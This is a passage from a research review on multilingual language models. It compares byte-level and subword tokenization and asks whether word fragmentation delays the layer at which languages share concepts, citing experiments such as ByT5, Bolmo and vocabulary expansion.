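| 101 languages (ByT5-Small) | 74.7 | 65.1 |

The nested text has no meaning, but the model trained on it came within eight points of the real-language models on inference. In Portuguese it scored 65.7%, almost the same as de Souza and colleagues' Chinese model on the same dataset, though that model was much smaller. Inference scores are therefore weak evidence that a model has transferred meaning between languages. Question answering separates the models better, but the nested model still scored 67.2 in Arabic, against 78.2 for the Arabic model.

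The averages understate ByT5's lead because they include Portuguese, for which Abonizio and colleagues used different datasets. In Portuguese, ByT5 scored 16 points below the single-language model on inference and 23 points below it on question answering. Without Portuguese, ByT5 leads by 4.1 points on inference and 9.3 on question answering. ByT5 was trained on 16 times as much text in total, so it was trained on less text in any given language than the single-language model was, unless that language made up more than a sixteenth of ByT5's training text. With 101 languages in the mixture, probably few did, if any. ByT5's lead therefore suggests that text in other languages helped, but it could also come from the greater amount of training, since even training on nested nonsense improved the scores.

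### Translating a language the model never trained on

In zero-shot tests, the model gets no training in the second language. Sreedhar, Wan and colleagues (2022), in *Local Byte Fusion for Neural Machine Translation*, trained small translation models on English and a language with plenty of data, then tested them on a related language with the same script. They compared a subword model, a plain byte model and a byte model with a fusion step. In the fusion step, the bytes pass through one encoder layer, and four filters then combine them in groups of one, two, three and four, the possible lengths of a UTF-8 character. The model applies a learned weight to each group size and passes the result through the remaining five encoder layers.

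| Trained on | Tested on | Unknown tokens for the subword model | Subword (BLEU) | Byte (BLEU) | Byte with fusion (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish | Azerbaijani | 41.5% | 3.7 | 6.9 | 7.8 |
| Russian | Belarusian | 48.1% | 1.7 | 3.9 | 5.3 |
| Portuguese | Galician | 23.7% | 7.6 | 15.2 | 16.7 |
| Czech | Slovak | 30.0% | 2.9 | 11.4 | 12.6 |
| Average | | | 4.0 | 9.4 | 10.6 |

Sreedhar and colleagues report a lead of up to 6.1 BLEU for the byte models, while the averages in their table give 6.6. Either lead reflects the tokenizer more than shared concepts. They built the subword model's tokenizer from the first language alone, so a quarter to a half of the second language's tokens were unknown to it, and the model lost the words they stood for. Modern tokenizers avoid this by falling back on bytes. The languages in each pair also share many similarly spelled words, so a byte model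 can, for example, translate much of the Slovak from its knowledge of Czech letter strings.

In another experiment, Sreedhar and colleagues trained one model to translate seven languages into English. The subword model averaged 19.2 BLEU, the plain byte model 18.6 and the fusion model 19.9. The fusion model merges bytes after the first layer, so its higher score agrees with CANINE's result that combining characters before the main layers helps. But bytes did not help Lao, the most fragmented language. The tokenizer cut Lao words into 9.5 pieces on average, and the subword model still scored higher, 9.2 to 6.4. The models had only 2,700 Lao sentences to train on, and no other language in the training data used the script. Sreedhar and colleagues suspect that a byte model needs more data than that to learn how to combine a script's bytes.

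### Commands in a script the training examples did not use

Fine-tuning a large multilingual model on English examples and then trying it in other languages can test sharing across scripts, which translation between related languages does not. In the ByT5 paper, large ByT5 models trail large mT5 models on XNLI. The gap is far wider on semantic parsing, which turns sentences into structured commands. *Evaluating Byte and Wordpiece Level Models for Massively Multilingual Semantic Parsing* (2022) compares the two models at different sizes, with training examples in English only (zero-shot) or in each test language.

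| Language (script) | Base size, zero-shot (mT5 / ByT5) | XL size, zero-shot (mT5 / ByT5) | XL size, examples in the language (mT5 / ByT5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afrikaans (Latin) | 21.6 / 51.1 | 58.0 / 59.7 | 65.9 / 69.3 |
| German (Latin) | 28.3 / 55.3 | 59.8 / 59.5 | 68.0 / 70.2 |
| Finnish (Latin) | 16.3 / 36.9 | 52.5 / 47.4 | 66.8 / 71.5 |
| Greek (Greek) | 17.4 / 31.5 | 57.2 / 27.9 | 66.6 / 68.7 |
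| Arabic (Arabic) | 14.6 / 27.8 | 43.6 / 23.3 | 61.1 / 66.0 |
| Bengali (Bengali) | 10.8 / 19.5 | 45.9 / 25.3 | 64.6 / 69.5 |
| Amharic (Ethiopic) | 4.7 / 15.9 | 40.7 / 22.0 | 62.0 / 65.8 |

At the base size, ByT5 scores higher than mT5 in every language. At the XL size, it is about level with mT5 in Afrikaans and German but far behind in every language with a non-Latin script, by 29 points in Greek. ByT5's zero-shot scores in Greek and Arabic fall as the model grows, while mT5's rise steeply. With examples in the test language, ByT5 leads in all seven languages, so the large model can handle Greek and Arabic but fails to transfer what it learned from the English examples.

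The obvious explanation is that ByT5's representations of Greek and English have less in common than mT5's. Another is that fine-tuning damages the model, as prolonged training on German did in Edman and colleagues' translation experiment. Fine-tuning on English commands could damage the same early layers, which process Greek letters, and leave any shared concepts in later layers intact but inaccessible from Greek text. Repeating the test with those early layers frozen would help separate the two explanations.

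### Shared symbols and shared facts

Every language in a byte model uses the same 256 symbols, but this doesn't guarantee that the model shares knowledge across languages. In *False Friends Are Not Foes*, Kallini, Jurafsky and colleagues (2025) describe byte models as the extreme case of vocabulary overlap, and they tested how much overlap matters in subword models. They trained small bilingual models on English and one of six other languages. In some models, they renumbered the second language's tokens so that the two languages shared only some tokens or none. The tokenizer still cut the text in the same places, so only the overlap changed.

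After fine-tuning on English XNLI examples, the ordinary English-Arabic model answered 61.3% of the Arabic questions correctly. With no shared tokens, the score was 32.9%, no better than guessing among three answers. When Kallini and colleagues let the languages share only the half of the overlapping tokens whose meanings matched best, the score was 61.1%. In Arabic and Chinese text, these tokens are often English words.

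The text a byte model reads overlaps across languages in much the same places as a subword model's. In UTF-8, the byte for an English letter never occurs inside a Hindi, Arabic or Chinese character, so English and Hindi text share only spaces, digits, some punctuation and English words written in Latin letters. Although all languages are encoded with the same 256 byte values, the overlap is large only between languages that use the same script. This may be why small byte models transfer so well from English to Afrikaans or German. The lack of overlap between scripts cannot explain why ByT5-XL does worse than mT5 in Greek, because mT5's tokens for Greek and English words are mostly separate too.

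Overlap may matter even more for facts. Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, invented 2,048 facts, such as the existence of a company that sells silver-plated bicycles, and mixed documents about them into the training text of bilingual subword models. Each fact appeared 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in each language, independently. They then asked multiple-choice questions about the facts in one language, A, and fitted

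accuracy = α + β_A *N*_A + β_B *N*_B,

where *N*_A and *N*_B are the numbers of times a fact appeared in the two languages. The ratio β_B/β_A shows how much a mention in language B is worth for answering in language A. Gaber and colleagues average it over both directions and express it as a percentage.

A model with 360 million parameters trained on English and Arabic scored 0.9%. Learning a fact in one language barely helped it in the other, even though bilingual training had slightly improved its predictions of ordinary text. This is a reason for caution about D_T, which measures only prediction. Learning English can make a model better at predicting Arabic without enabling it to answer questions in Arabic using what it read in English.

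To find the cause, Gaber and colleagues trained a model on two copies of English that differed only in their token numbers. The score was −2.6%, meaning no transfer. When they made matching tokens in the two copies share a fifth of their input vectors, the score rose to 8.6%, and sharing half raised it to 82.7%. Separate tokens were therefore enough to stop facts from transferring, even between identical languages. But they are not the only barrier, because the score reached only 12.6% when they replaced Arabic words with English ones from a dictionary and spelled out the rest in Latin letters.

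English and Hindi letters have no bytes in common, so in a byte model the two languages are close to the case of two copies with separate tokens. But a byte means little by itself, and the model has to build words inside its layers anyway, so it could also learn matching representations for both languages. Inserting the same invented facts into its training text would show whether it does. This would test shared knowledge better than D_T, although it would not show at which layer the sharing takes place.

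### Shared grammar in subword models

Research on subword models has gone further, and a study of byte models would have to meet the same standard. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the middle layer of two eight-billion-parameter models, Llama 3, which was trained mostly on English, and Aya 23, which was designed to cover 23 languages. They then trained a probe for each language and grammatical property, such as plural number or past tense, and found the 32 autoencoder features that most influenced each probe.

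For a given property, languages shared up to half of these features. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages with grammatical gender. When Brinkmann and colleagues switched off the most widely shared quarter of the features, the probes' accuracy in Llama 3 dropped to 64%. Switching off every feature shared by two or more languages lowered it only slightly further, to 61%. A small set of widely shared features therefore carried most of the information the probes used.

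They also raised or lowered the value of one shared feature while the model translated a sentence. This often changed the translation from present to past tense or from singular to plural, usually without affecting other properties. They had to set the feature well outside its normal range, and the output was sometimes nonsense. Still, the experiment shows that these features can affect what the model writes, which a probe alone cannot show.

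The study covers only one layer, so it does not compare depths. A byte version would need autoencoders at many layers and a different way of reading each sentence. Brinkmann and colleagues summed the states of all the tokens in a sentence. In a byte model, that sum would give more weight to words with long encodings and include the unfinished states that hurt Dang and colleagues' probes.

### Whether the shared space leans towards English

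Researchers disagree about whether the shared space in the middle layers is language-neutral or closer to English. Wendler and colleagues used the logit lens on Llama 2 and found that its concepts were closer to English. They reject the simplest explanation, that the model translates into English and works from there, and argue that the middle layers represent concepts in a space partly separate from the directions that represent words. About 90% of Llama 2's training text was English, which could explain why its concepts are closer to English.

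Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, make the stronger claim that models choose the main words of a sentence in an English-centred space. They had four large models write sentences in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin, and used the logit lens to check whether each word's English equivalent appeared in the layers before the word itself did. In Mandarin this happened for 41% of words in Aya 23, the most multilingual of the four, and for 71% in Gemma 2. In Llama 3.1 and Aya 23, it was common for nouns and verbs and rare for function words such as "the".

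Schut and colleagues then tested the claim with steering vectors. A steering vector is the difference between a model's internal states for two meanings, such as "love" and "hate". Adding it to the model's states during writing pushes the text towards one of those meanings. Vectors computed from English sentences steered French, German, Dutch and Mandarin text better than vectors computed from those languages. Schut and colleagues argue that vectors from any language would work equally well if the space were universal.

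This does not settle the dispute, because a model that has read far more English may have cleaner English representations, and vectors from them would steer better even if every language used the same space. Dumas and colleagues' averaged concepts and the shared features in Harrasse and colleagues' model trained without English both favour a shared space. The findings are compatible if all languages share one space whose directions fit English best.

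A bias towards English could delay shared concepts in other languages even if the tokenizer played no part. If concepts are represented closer to English words, a Hindi word may need more layers to reach them, however the model splits it. A byte model trained mostly on English could show the same delay, so an experiment testing whether the vocabulary causes the delay would have to train the models being compared on the same mixture of languages.

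Schut and colleagues also come close to comparing depth across languages. They asked models for the capitals of countries in English, German, Dutch and French, damaged the models' internal states, and restored them piece by piece to see which ones brought back the right answer. In Aya 23, the important states were in similar layers in all four languages. These languages all use Latin letters, though, so the result does not cover heavily fragmented text. Schut and colleagues list uneven token counts as a limitation, because the method works token by token and they had to align the languages using rules of thumb. Using bytes would not remove this problem, since translations differ in byte length too.

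Steering would suit byte models better than the logit lens, which shows only the next byte. A researcher could compute a vector from English sentences, add it at one layer at a time while the model writes Hindi, and find the earliest layer where the vector changes the topic. This would show where the model can use a shared meaning while writing, but the model could form that meaning at a different layer while reading.

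### One language in two scripts

Serbs write their language in both Latin and Cyrillic letters, and a simple table converts one into the other, so the script of a sentence can change while its language stays the same. In *One Language, Two Scripts*, Karne (2026) ran 30 Serbian sentences in both scripts through five Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters, along with paraphrases and unrelated sentences for comparison. Karne used existing sparse autoencoders with 65,536 features to identify the features active at the last token of each sentence, and then compared sentences by Jaccard similarity. This is the number of features active in both sentences divided by the number active in at least one.

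| Pair of sentences | Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|
| Same sentence, Latin and Cyrillic | 0.58 |
| Sentence and its paraphrase, same script | 0.54 |
| Sentence and its paraphrase, different scripts | 0.47 |
| Unrelated Serbian sentences, different scripts | 0.28 |
| Unrelated sentences, Serbian and English | 0.19 |

Changing the script altered the active features slightly less than rewording the sentence did. Similarity between the two versions of a sentence rose with model size, from 0.50 in the smallest model to 0.65 in the largest, while similarity between unrelated sentences fell from about 0.42 to 0.21.

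Karne reports overlapping features for two scripts that have no tokens in common. This does not necessarily contradict Gaber and colleagues' finding that separate tokens keep knowledge apart, because the two studies measure different things. Overlapping features show that a model represents two versions of a sentence in similar ways, but not that a fact learned in one script is available in the other. Gemma also learned from ordinary web text, where shared numbers, foreign names and pages that use both scripts can link the two, while Gaber and colleagues' two copies of English had no such links. Karne did not test whether the shared features affect what the models write.

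The experiment does not test fragmentation either, because Gemma's tokenizer gives the two versions of a sentence nearly the same number of tokens, with a difference of one or two on average. In a byte model, the Serbian word for "water" takes four bytes in Latin letters (*voda*) and eight in Cyrillic (вода). If the model formed the concept in a later layer for вода, the delay could not come from grammar or meaning, but it could still come from the amount of training text in each script. Karne averaged the results over three or four layers in each model, so a depth comparison would also need separate results for every layer.

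*RomanLens* (Saji, Husain and colleagues, 2025) gives a rough estimate of how many extra layers a script can require in subword models. The study applied activation patching and the logit lens to Llama 2, Gemma 2 and Mistral models, using Hindi, Tamil, Georgian and four other languages in their native scripts and in Latin letters. The models encoded concepts similarly in both scripts, but when they translated into Latin letters, the answer usually appeared one or two layers earlier than in the native script. For example, when Llama 2 13B translates "flower" into Malayalam, "push", the start of *pushpam*, appears before the first piece of the native spelling.

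A gap of one or two layers out of the 40 in Llama 2 13B would be at most 0.05 in relative depth. But the gap is in the layer where an answer takes shape, while the delay hypothesis is about reading. The tokenizer may also contribute to the gap, since a Latin piece such as "push" identifies the word better than a single Malayalam letter does, which makes the word easier for the lens to detect.

### The missing comparison

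Searches found no study comparing the layers at which different languages reach shared concepts in ByT5, CANINE or a model that groups bytes into patches. The searches centred on ByT5, so they could have missed a study of one of the other designs. The closest finding in an older encoder comes from *First Align, then Predict* (2021), which reports that the lower layers of mBERT, the baseline for CANINE, align languages and that this alignment survives fine-tuning. In ByT5, fine-tuning on one language can partly undo what the lower layers do, so the two encoders may not behave alike.

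Byte models carry something useful from one language to another, since pretraining on a different language helped in all 27 language pairs that de Souza and colleagues tested. Transfer to related languages with the same script works well, even in small models. In the largest comparison across scripts, the subword model did much better than the byte model, which is evidence that a shared set of symbols does not produce shared concepts by itself.

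This evidence doesn't show at which layer languages begin to share concepts. A byte model in which Hindi and English meet at layer 4 of 24 could transfer as well as one in which they meet at layer 16, as long as the remaining layers are enough for the task. Poor transfer is also ambiguous. ByT5-XL might form its Greek concepts too late, form them in a separate space, or form them normally until fine-tuning on English damages the layers that process Greek. Distinguishing these cases would require measurements at each layer of a model trained on all the languages together. MonoByte's models are unsuitable because each was trained on a single language.

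## Changing the input units of a trained multilingual model

Changing how text enters an existing multilingual model takes less compute than training a multilingual byte model. Researchers can add whole words to the existing model's vocabulary, attach new layers that read bytes or images, or split its input into smaller pieces than usual. The main layers, along with any concepts they hold, stay largely the same.

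Changing a trained model's input units is a different test from training on bytes from the start. A new byte model can develop its concepts at any depth. In a trained model, the layers where Hindi and English share features are already in place, and the experiment shows whether Hindi words reach those features more easily when split into fewer pieces. At best, Hindi would match English, because English words mostly enter whole and still need several layers to reach the shared features. A failure would be hard to interpret, because the later layers learned to work with Hindi words that the earlier layers had assembled.

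Another difficulty is that most of these experiments train the new parts on text in the target language, which can teach the model more of that language whatever its input units are. To separate the effect of this extra training from the effect of the new input units, a researcher has to train the original model on the same text with its original tokenizer.

### Adding whole words to the vocabulary

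The standard remedy for over-segmentation is to add entries for one language to a trained tokenizer. Each entry needs a new input vector and a new row in the output layer. Developers usually pick frequent strings and give them random vectors or the average of their pieces' vectors. Mehta and colleagues instead used the model's internal states, building on the method of *From Tokens to Words*.

In one method, researchers run a fragmented word through the model and record its states after every layer. They then substitute each state for every X in a new prompt of the form "In English: X, X, X,". If the model then writes the word, the state identifies it, and the word becomes a new vocabulary entry. To make the entry's vectors, they take the state at the word's last piece from the earliest layer whose state passed this test, and rotate it into the space of the input and output vectors. They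 fit the rotation on words that were already single tokens. A new Odia entry therefore starts with roughly the representation that the model previously needed several layers to compute.

Mehta and colleagues' own version, FragMend, also adds parts of words. With a sample of 1,000 text sequences, it produced two to three times as many new entries as adding whole words alone, and saved up to three times as many tokens in languages such as Burmese. But new entries take priority over old ones, so a short new entry can split a word into more pieces. Adding "elop" could turn "deve", "lop", "ment" into "de", "v", "elop", "ment". When the researchers left out entries shorter than three characters, Gujarati accuracy on Belebele, a reading test with four possible answers per question, rose from 55.0% to 68.2%.

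The researchers froze every existing weight of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and trained only the vectors of the new vocabulary entries. They did this separately for 14 languages, using up to 20,000 text sequences for each. For Odia, this came to about 39 million tokens, which training passed over three times.

In several languages with non-Latin scripts, entries whose starting vectors came from internal states scored about 20 points higher than the same entries with other starting vectors. All versions trained on the same text, so extra text cannot explain the gain.

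The expanded models did not beat the original. The table shows chrF++ scores for translation from English into six languages, using the expanded version that adds only whole words.

| Language | Tokens relative to English, original tokenizer | Original model | Expanded model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serbian | 2.4 | 48.3 | 47.8 |
| Persian | 2.6 | 45.8 | 45.2 |
| Hindi | 4.5 | 49.7 | 45.3 |
| Gujarati | 6.8 | 41.0 | 39.9 |
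| Burmese | 9.0 | 31.4 | 28.5 |
| Odia | 9.8 | 38.0 | 35.6 |

Mehta and colleagues distrust these scores because chrF++ penalizes synonyms and alternative spellings of names. When they had GPT-5.5 rate the translations, it also scored the original model higher in all six languages, although its ratings agreed poorly with those of human experts in Gujarati.

If fragmentation seriously harmed the models by delaying concepts, whole words should have improved the translation scores, especially with extra text in the language. The lack of improvement is only weak evidence against the delay hypothesis, because translation from English tests how a model writes Odia, and the hypothesis is about how it reads Odia. The expanded models also achieved less than half of the possible token savings when writing most of the languages with non-Latin scripts. Topic classification tests reading more directly,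 and four smaller Qwen3.5 models scored about the same on it after expansion as before in Amharic, Gujarati, Odia and Burmese.

The method worked poorly in languages that Qwen3 does not officially support, probably because the model's internal states for them are weak. Improving the input to the main layers helps little if those layers have not learned the language.

Of the experiments that change a trained model's input, the one by Mehta and colleagues comes closest to measuring depth. They find the earliest layer at which the model can repeat a word and use this layer to build vectors. It is almost a formation layer, although repeating a word shows only that the state identifies the word, not that it holds the meaning. They compare models by tokens saved and test scores. The average layer in each language, before and after vocabulary expansion, would show whether fragmented words become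 available later and whether adding them as whole entries removes the lag.

### New byte layers around a frozen core

A Byte Latent Transformer groups bytes into patches, starting a new patch where the next byte is hard to predict. Its global layers receive only patches, so developers can keep those layers and replace everything around them. Kirdey and Kanavalau describe such an experiment at their company, Inflection AI, in *One Brain, Many Tongues*. They froze the global layers of Meta's model, then trained a separate entropy model and fine-tuned the local encoder and decoder for each new language. The retrained parts make up about 4% of the parameters.

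They also made every patch start at the beginning of a character, which avoids the split Devanagari characters that entropy patching tends to produce. They trained the models on text from FineWeb-2, a multilingual collection of web pages, and tested them on Belebele.

Kirdey and Kanavalau say that the adapted models outperformed Meta's original across languages and needed fewer patches for the same prompts than Llama 3's tokenizer needs tokens. They don't name the languages or give scores in the text of the post, which is a company's report on its own work.

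If the gains are real, they must come from the patches the global layers received or from how the decoder used their output, because the global layers themselves did not change. Those layers may have been able to do more with these languages than Meta's patches allowed. But the adapted models also had additional training on the languages, which the original model did not. Extra text, better boundaries and the rule about whole characters could each explain the improvement. Fine-tuning the encoder and decoder on the same text while keeping Meta's entropy model would separate the effect of the text from that of the boundaries. The post also includes no analysis of which layer any concept forms in.

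*KazByte* proposes a similar change for a subword model but reports no results for it. It targets Kazakh, in which Qwen's tokenizer splits one verb form meaning "from your act of running" into 10 to 12 tokens. The plan is to attach a byte encoder and decoder, with about 304 million parameters in total, to Qwen2.5-7B and train them while Qwen is frozen. The new parts would then be frozen while only Qwen's attention weights train on Kazakh text. The hypothesis is that the resulting model would match or beat the original Qwen on Kazakh tests.

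The first stage uses only English and Chinese text, so that the frozen layers receive familiar material. This could be a weakness, because an encoder trained only on English and Chinese would then have to turn Kazakh words, written in Cyrillic, into useful patches. The plan also includes an optional training term that pulls patch states towards the original Qwen's states at chosen layers. A byte version trained with this term would learn to reproduce the subword model's timing, so it would be a poor test of whether bytes change that timing.

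Other parts of the plan are more useful for testing the delay hypothesis. One comparison model is Qwen with added Kazakh vocabulary and further training on Kazakh, which would help show how much of any gain comes from the extra text. Another test measures how far apart the model's representations of the same Kazakh text are in Cyrillic and Latin letters. Repeating this measurement at every layer would show whether the model needs more layers to reach the same state from the script that uses more bytes.

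### A byte model that copies its tokenizer

*Bolmo* (Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger conversion with full results. The team converted Olmo 3 7B, a subword model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), into a byte model. The new model keeps Olmo's main layers and adds one small layer that reads bytes, a network that decides where each patch ends, and four small layers that write bytes.

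In the first stage, the researchers froze the main layers and trained the new parts to imitate the subword model on about 43 billion bytes of text. The boundary network learned to split text where Olmo's tokenizer does, and soon matched it more than 99% of the time. The byte-reading layer learned to produce patches that lead to the same internal states as the original tokens. Training it to match the states after four main layers worked substantially better than training it to match the inputs directly. In the second stage, they trained the whole model on about 173 billion bytes.

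| Test | Olmo 3 7B (subwords) | Bolmo 7B (bytes) |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling and characters, English | 56.9 | 78.6 |
| Spelling and characters, other languages | 55.1 | 71.6 |
| Computer code | 39.5 | 40.7 |
| Mathematics | 55.3 | 48.9 |
| Multiple choice, science subjects | 66.3 | 65.5 |
| Multiple choice, other subjects | 77.7 | 75.8 |

Bolmo is far better than the original Olmo 3 at tasks about letters and slightly worse at most others. As a control, Minixhofer and colleagues gave Olmo 3 the same amount of further training on the same text. They attribute most of Bolmo's losses to the continued training rather than the switch to bytes. The text included 75 million tokens of synthetic exercises on characters, which would help any model with letter tasks, but Bolmo still beat the retrained Olmo 3 on those tasks. The only test in other languages covers their characters, so the results do not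 show whether Bolmo connects words across languages any better.

Bolmo is unlikely to show whether fragmentation delays shared concepts, because it keeps much of the vocabulary that it appears to remove. Its boundaries follow the tokenizer's, and the second stage of training still rewards it for matching them. It also keeps Olmo's table of token vectors, and adds to each byte the vector of the longest vocabulary entry that ends at that byte. A Hindi word that Olmo cut into six pieces would probably reach Bolmo's main layers in about six pieces too. If fragmentation delays concepts, Bolmo should show the same delay as Olmo.

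Bolmo may not copy the tokenizer equally well in every language. The boundary network sees one byte ahead, which is enough to tell "flowers" from "flowerbed" after the "r". Kim found that in Devanagari, one byte ahead in UTF-8 is often too little to tell where a written character ends. The figure of over 99% comes from a training mixture that is probably almost all English, so an error rate many times higher in Hindi would hardly change it.

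The study provides evidence that a model's main layers keep their role when its input changes. Ai2 had also trained a version of Olmo 3 to follow instructions. Minixhofer and colleagues took the difference between its main layers and those of the ordinary Olmo 3 and added it to Bolmo's main layers, without further training. Bolmo's score on an instruction-following test rose from 31.1% to 67.4%, about the same as the instruction-trained Olmo's 66.9%. This transfer would be unlikely to work if the second stage had reorganized the main layers. The result suggests that a converted model could be compared with its source layer by layer, but they compare the two models' states only for training and do not look for the layer where a concept forms.

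Bolmo's training method could also support a proper test of fragmentation. The Bolmo researchers made a smaller version of the model faster by removing some of the tokenizer's boundaries from the training target, which made the patches longer. Someone could train one copy of a model with boundaries removed only within Hindi words, and a second copy on the same text with the original boundaries. The copies would then differ mainly in how many pieces each Hindi word has when it enters the main layers.

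### One vector per word

Lotz, Setiawan and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Vocabulary Constraints with Pixel-level Fallback*, gave the language model's main layers one vector for each word. Their added network draws the word as an image and cuts it into small squares of two letters each. Four attention layers process a word's squares together, and the average of the results replaces the word's tokens as input to the language model. For Thai, which has no spaces between words, they used a separate program to find the words.

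Lotz and colleagues compared this network with an otherwise identical one that reads bytes, with a tokenizer that has up to 32,000 new entries for the language, and with the original tokenizer. They used SmolLM2, with 360 million or 1.7 billion parameters, and Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, with 3.8 billion. All three are mainly English models. They first trained the new parts on translation into English with the language model frozen, then tuned both together. The table gives chrF++ scores for the smallest and largest models.

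| Model | Source language | Tokens replaced by one word vector | Original tokenizer | New entries | Byte network | Pixel network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-360M | Hindi | 5.1 | 53.2 | 48.3 | 53.2 | 56.8 |
| SmolLM2-360M | Russian | 4.7 | 53.9 | 53.0 | 55.0 | 56.0 |
| SmolLM2-360M | Thai | 8.6 | 36.5 | 34.8 | 46.9 | 48.6 |
| Phi-3-mini | Hindi | 5.1 | 57.3 | 54.7 | 59.5 | 60.9 |
| Phi-3-mini | Russian | 2.2 | 57.9 | 57.8 | 57.8 | 58.2 |
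| Phi-3-mini | Thai | 5.1 | 51.1 | 50.4 | 52.0 | 53.1 |

The largest gain is in Thai with SmolLM2, whose tokenizer cuts Thai into the most pieces. Russian gains almost nothing with Phi-3-mini, whose tokenizer cuts it much less. Both results are what one would expect if fragmentation were harmful, but three languages are too few to establish a trend.

Extra text cannot explain why the pixel and byte networks beat the new vocabulary entries, because all three trained on identical data. The new entries probably did badly because they started from random vectors and had too little training. Mehta and colleagues' results show how much the starting vectors matter. The comparison with the original tokenizer is harder to interpret because the pixel network has 92 million parameters that can all learn about Hindi, about a quarter as many as the whole of SmolLM2-360M. It also has four layers of its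 own, so much of the work of assembling words may have moved there from the main layers without getting any shorter.

Lotz and colleagues used the pixel networks they had trained on Hindi translation to sort short texts by topic in ten languages written in Devanagari. Average accuracy rose from 40.1% to 65.1% with SmolLM2-360M but fell from 69.3% to 45.6% with Phi-3-mini. They suspect the drop occurred because the network had adapted too closely to translation.

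In another experiment, the networks trained on one language and then for 100 steps on Ukrainian. With SmolLM2-360M, the byte network scored 39.2 after Russian, which shares most of its letters with Ukrainian, but only 19.3 after Spanish. It scored 15.4 without training on an earlier language. Here too, byte input transferred well mainly between languages with the same script. The pixel network scored 44.4 after Russian and 29.8 after Spanish, so its advantage over the byte network was larger when the earlier language used different letters.

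Lotz and colleagues compared the vectors for Hindi and English words only where they enter the language model. A simple classifier could tell the two languages apart there every time. Translation of mixed Hindi and English text got worse when they used training methods meant to bring the two groups of vectors together, even where the distance between the groups' centres fell from 40.7 to 2.6. Separate inputs don't rule out shared concepts, since later layers could bring the languages together. Running the same classifier after every layer would show whether they do, though the test would also have to measure shared meaning, as well as differences between languages.

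### Forcing smaller pieces on a subword model

The reverse experiment increases fragmentation. A tokenizer cuts a text in one standard way, but its vocabulary usually allows many others, and a researcher can give the model any of them without changing its weights. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (Ghosh and Jyothi, 2026) compares the scores of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 3 12B when the same questions are cut in the standard way, at random, or into single characters. The comparison covers six tasks and 27 languages.

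With random cuts, the models lost on average 23.8% (Llama), 11.4% (Qwen) and 9.9% (Gemma) of their original scores. With single characters, they lost 41.0%, 16.1% and 20.9%. Since nothing was trained, extra text did not affect these results. Scores fell less in English than in most languages.

Having more pieces explains only part of the losses. Ghosh and Jyothi repeated one of the tests, a set of multiple-choice science questions, with unusual cuts that produced at most 5% more pieces than the standard ones. Accuracy still fell from 78.9% to 71.1% in Hungarian, from 78.3% to 73.0% in Arabic and from 66.9% to 62.5% in Hindi, but barely changed in English (88.0% to 87.9%). These cuts had rarely or never appeared in the models' training data, so unfamiliar pieces seem to reduce accuracy even when there are few extra pieces.

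Languages that are already heavily fragmented provide a useful comparison. Qwen's tokenizer cuts Gujarati almost into single characters by default, so a typical sentence has only about 13 possible cuts. Gemma's vocabulary allows about 10^60. Ghosh and Jyothi left such languages out of their main analysis but tested seven of them on the science questions, including these four:

| Language | Qwen3 8B, standard cuts (% correct) | Qwen3 8B, characters | Gemma 3 12B, standard cuts | Gemma 3 12B, characters |
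|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 57.7 | 53.0 | 65.6 | 47.0 |
| Gujarati | 54.3 | 52.8 | 60.8 | 50.3 |
| Tamil | 36.1 | 31.8 | 40.8 | 31.3 |
| Telugu | 42.7 | 42.0 | 44.8 | 36.0 |

Gemma does better than Qwen on all seven languages with standard tokenization, but worse on six of them when the text is split into single characters. Qwen was trained on pieces close to single characters in these languages. This is some evidence that a model can adapt to very small pieces when it trains on them, as a byte model does, though the two models also differ in size and training data. It also means that the drop in performance from forcing smaller pieces on a trained model overstates the harm to a model trained on those pieces.

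Ghosh and Jyothi then fine-tuned Qwen on 1,116 English questions, with up to 30 copies of each. When the copies were cut differently, average accuracy on character input across all the languages rose from 66.0% to 69.2%. With 30 identical copies in the standard cuts, it rose to 67.9%, so more than half of the gain came from the additional training. Ghosh and Jyothi take the 69.2% result as evidence that varied cuts make the model more robust.

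They also used the models' internal states at the end of each sentence to pick out its translation. Standard tokenization gave the best results in all three models, and other tokenizations hurt results most in Thai. But they read only the final layer, where the state has to predict the next word in a particular language. Harrasse and colleagues found that features shared by several languages are most common in the middle layers. A drop in the final layer therefore does not show that the shared concept formed late or was missing.

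Measuring alignment at every layer would make this a direct test of whether fragmentation delays shared concepts in a subword model, because the sentence and the weights stay the same while the number of pieces changes. Gemma would suit the test better than Qwen for Gujarati, since Gemma's vocabulary allows text to be split into pieces of many lengths. Random splits into pieces of the standard length would show how much of the delay comes from unfamiliar pieces. If alignment reached its threshold at a later layer as the pieces got smaller, and the delay was larger than unfamiliar splits alone caused, fragmentation would be delaying the shared concept.
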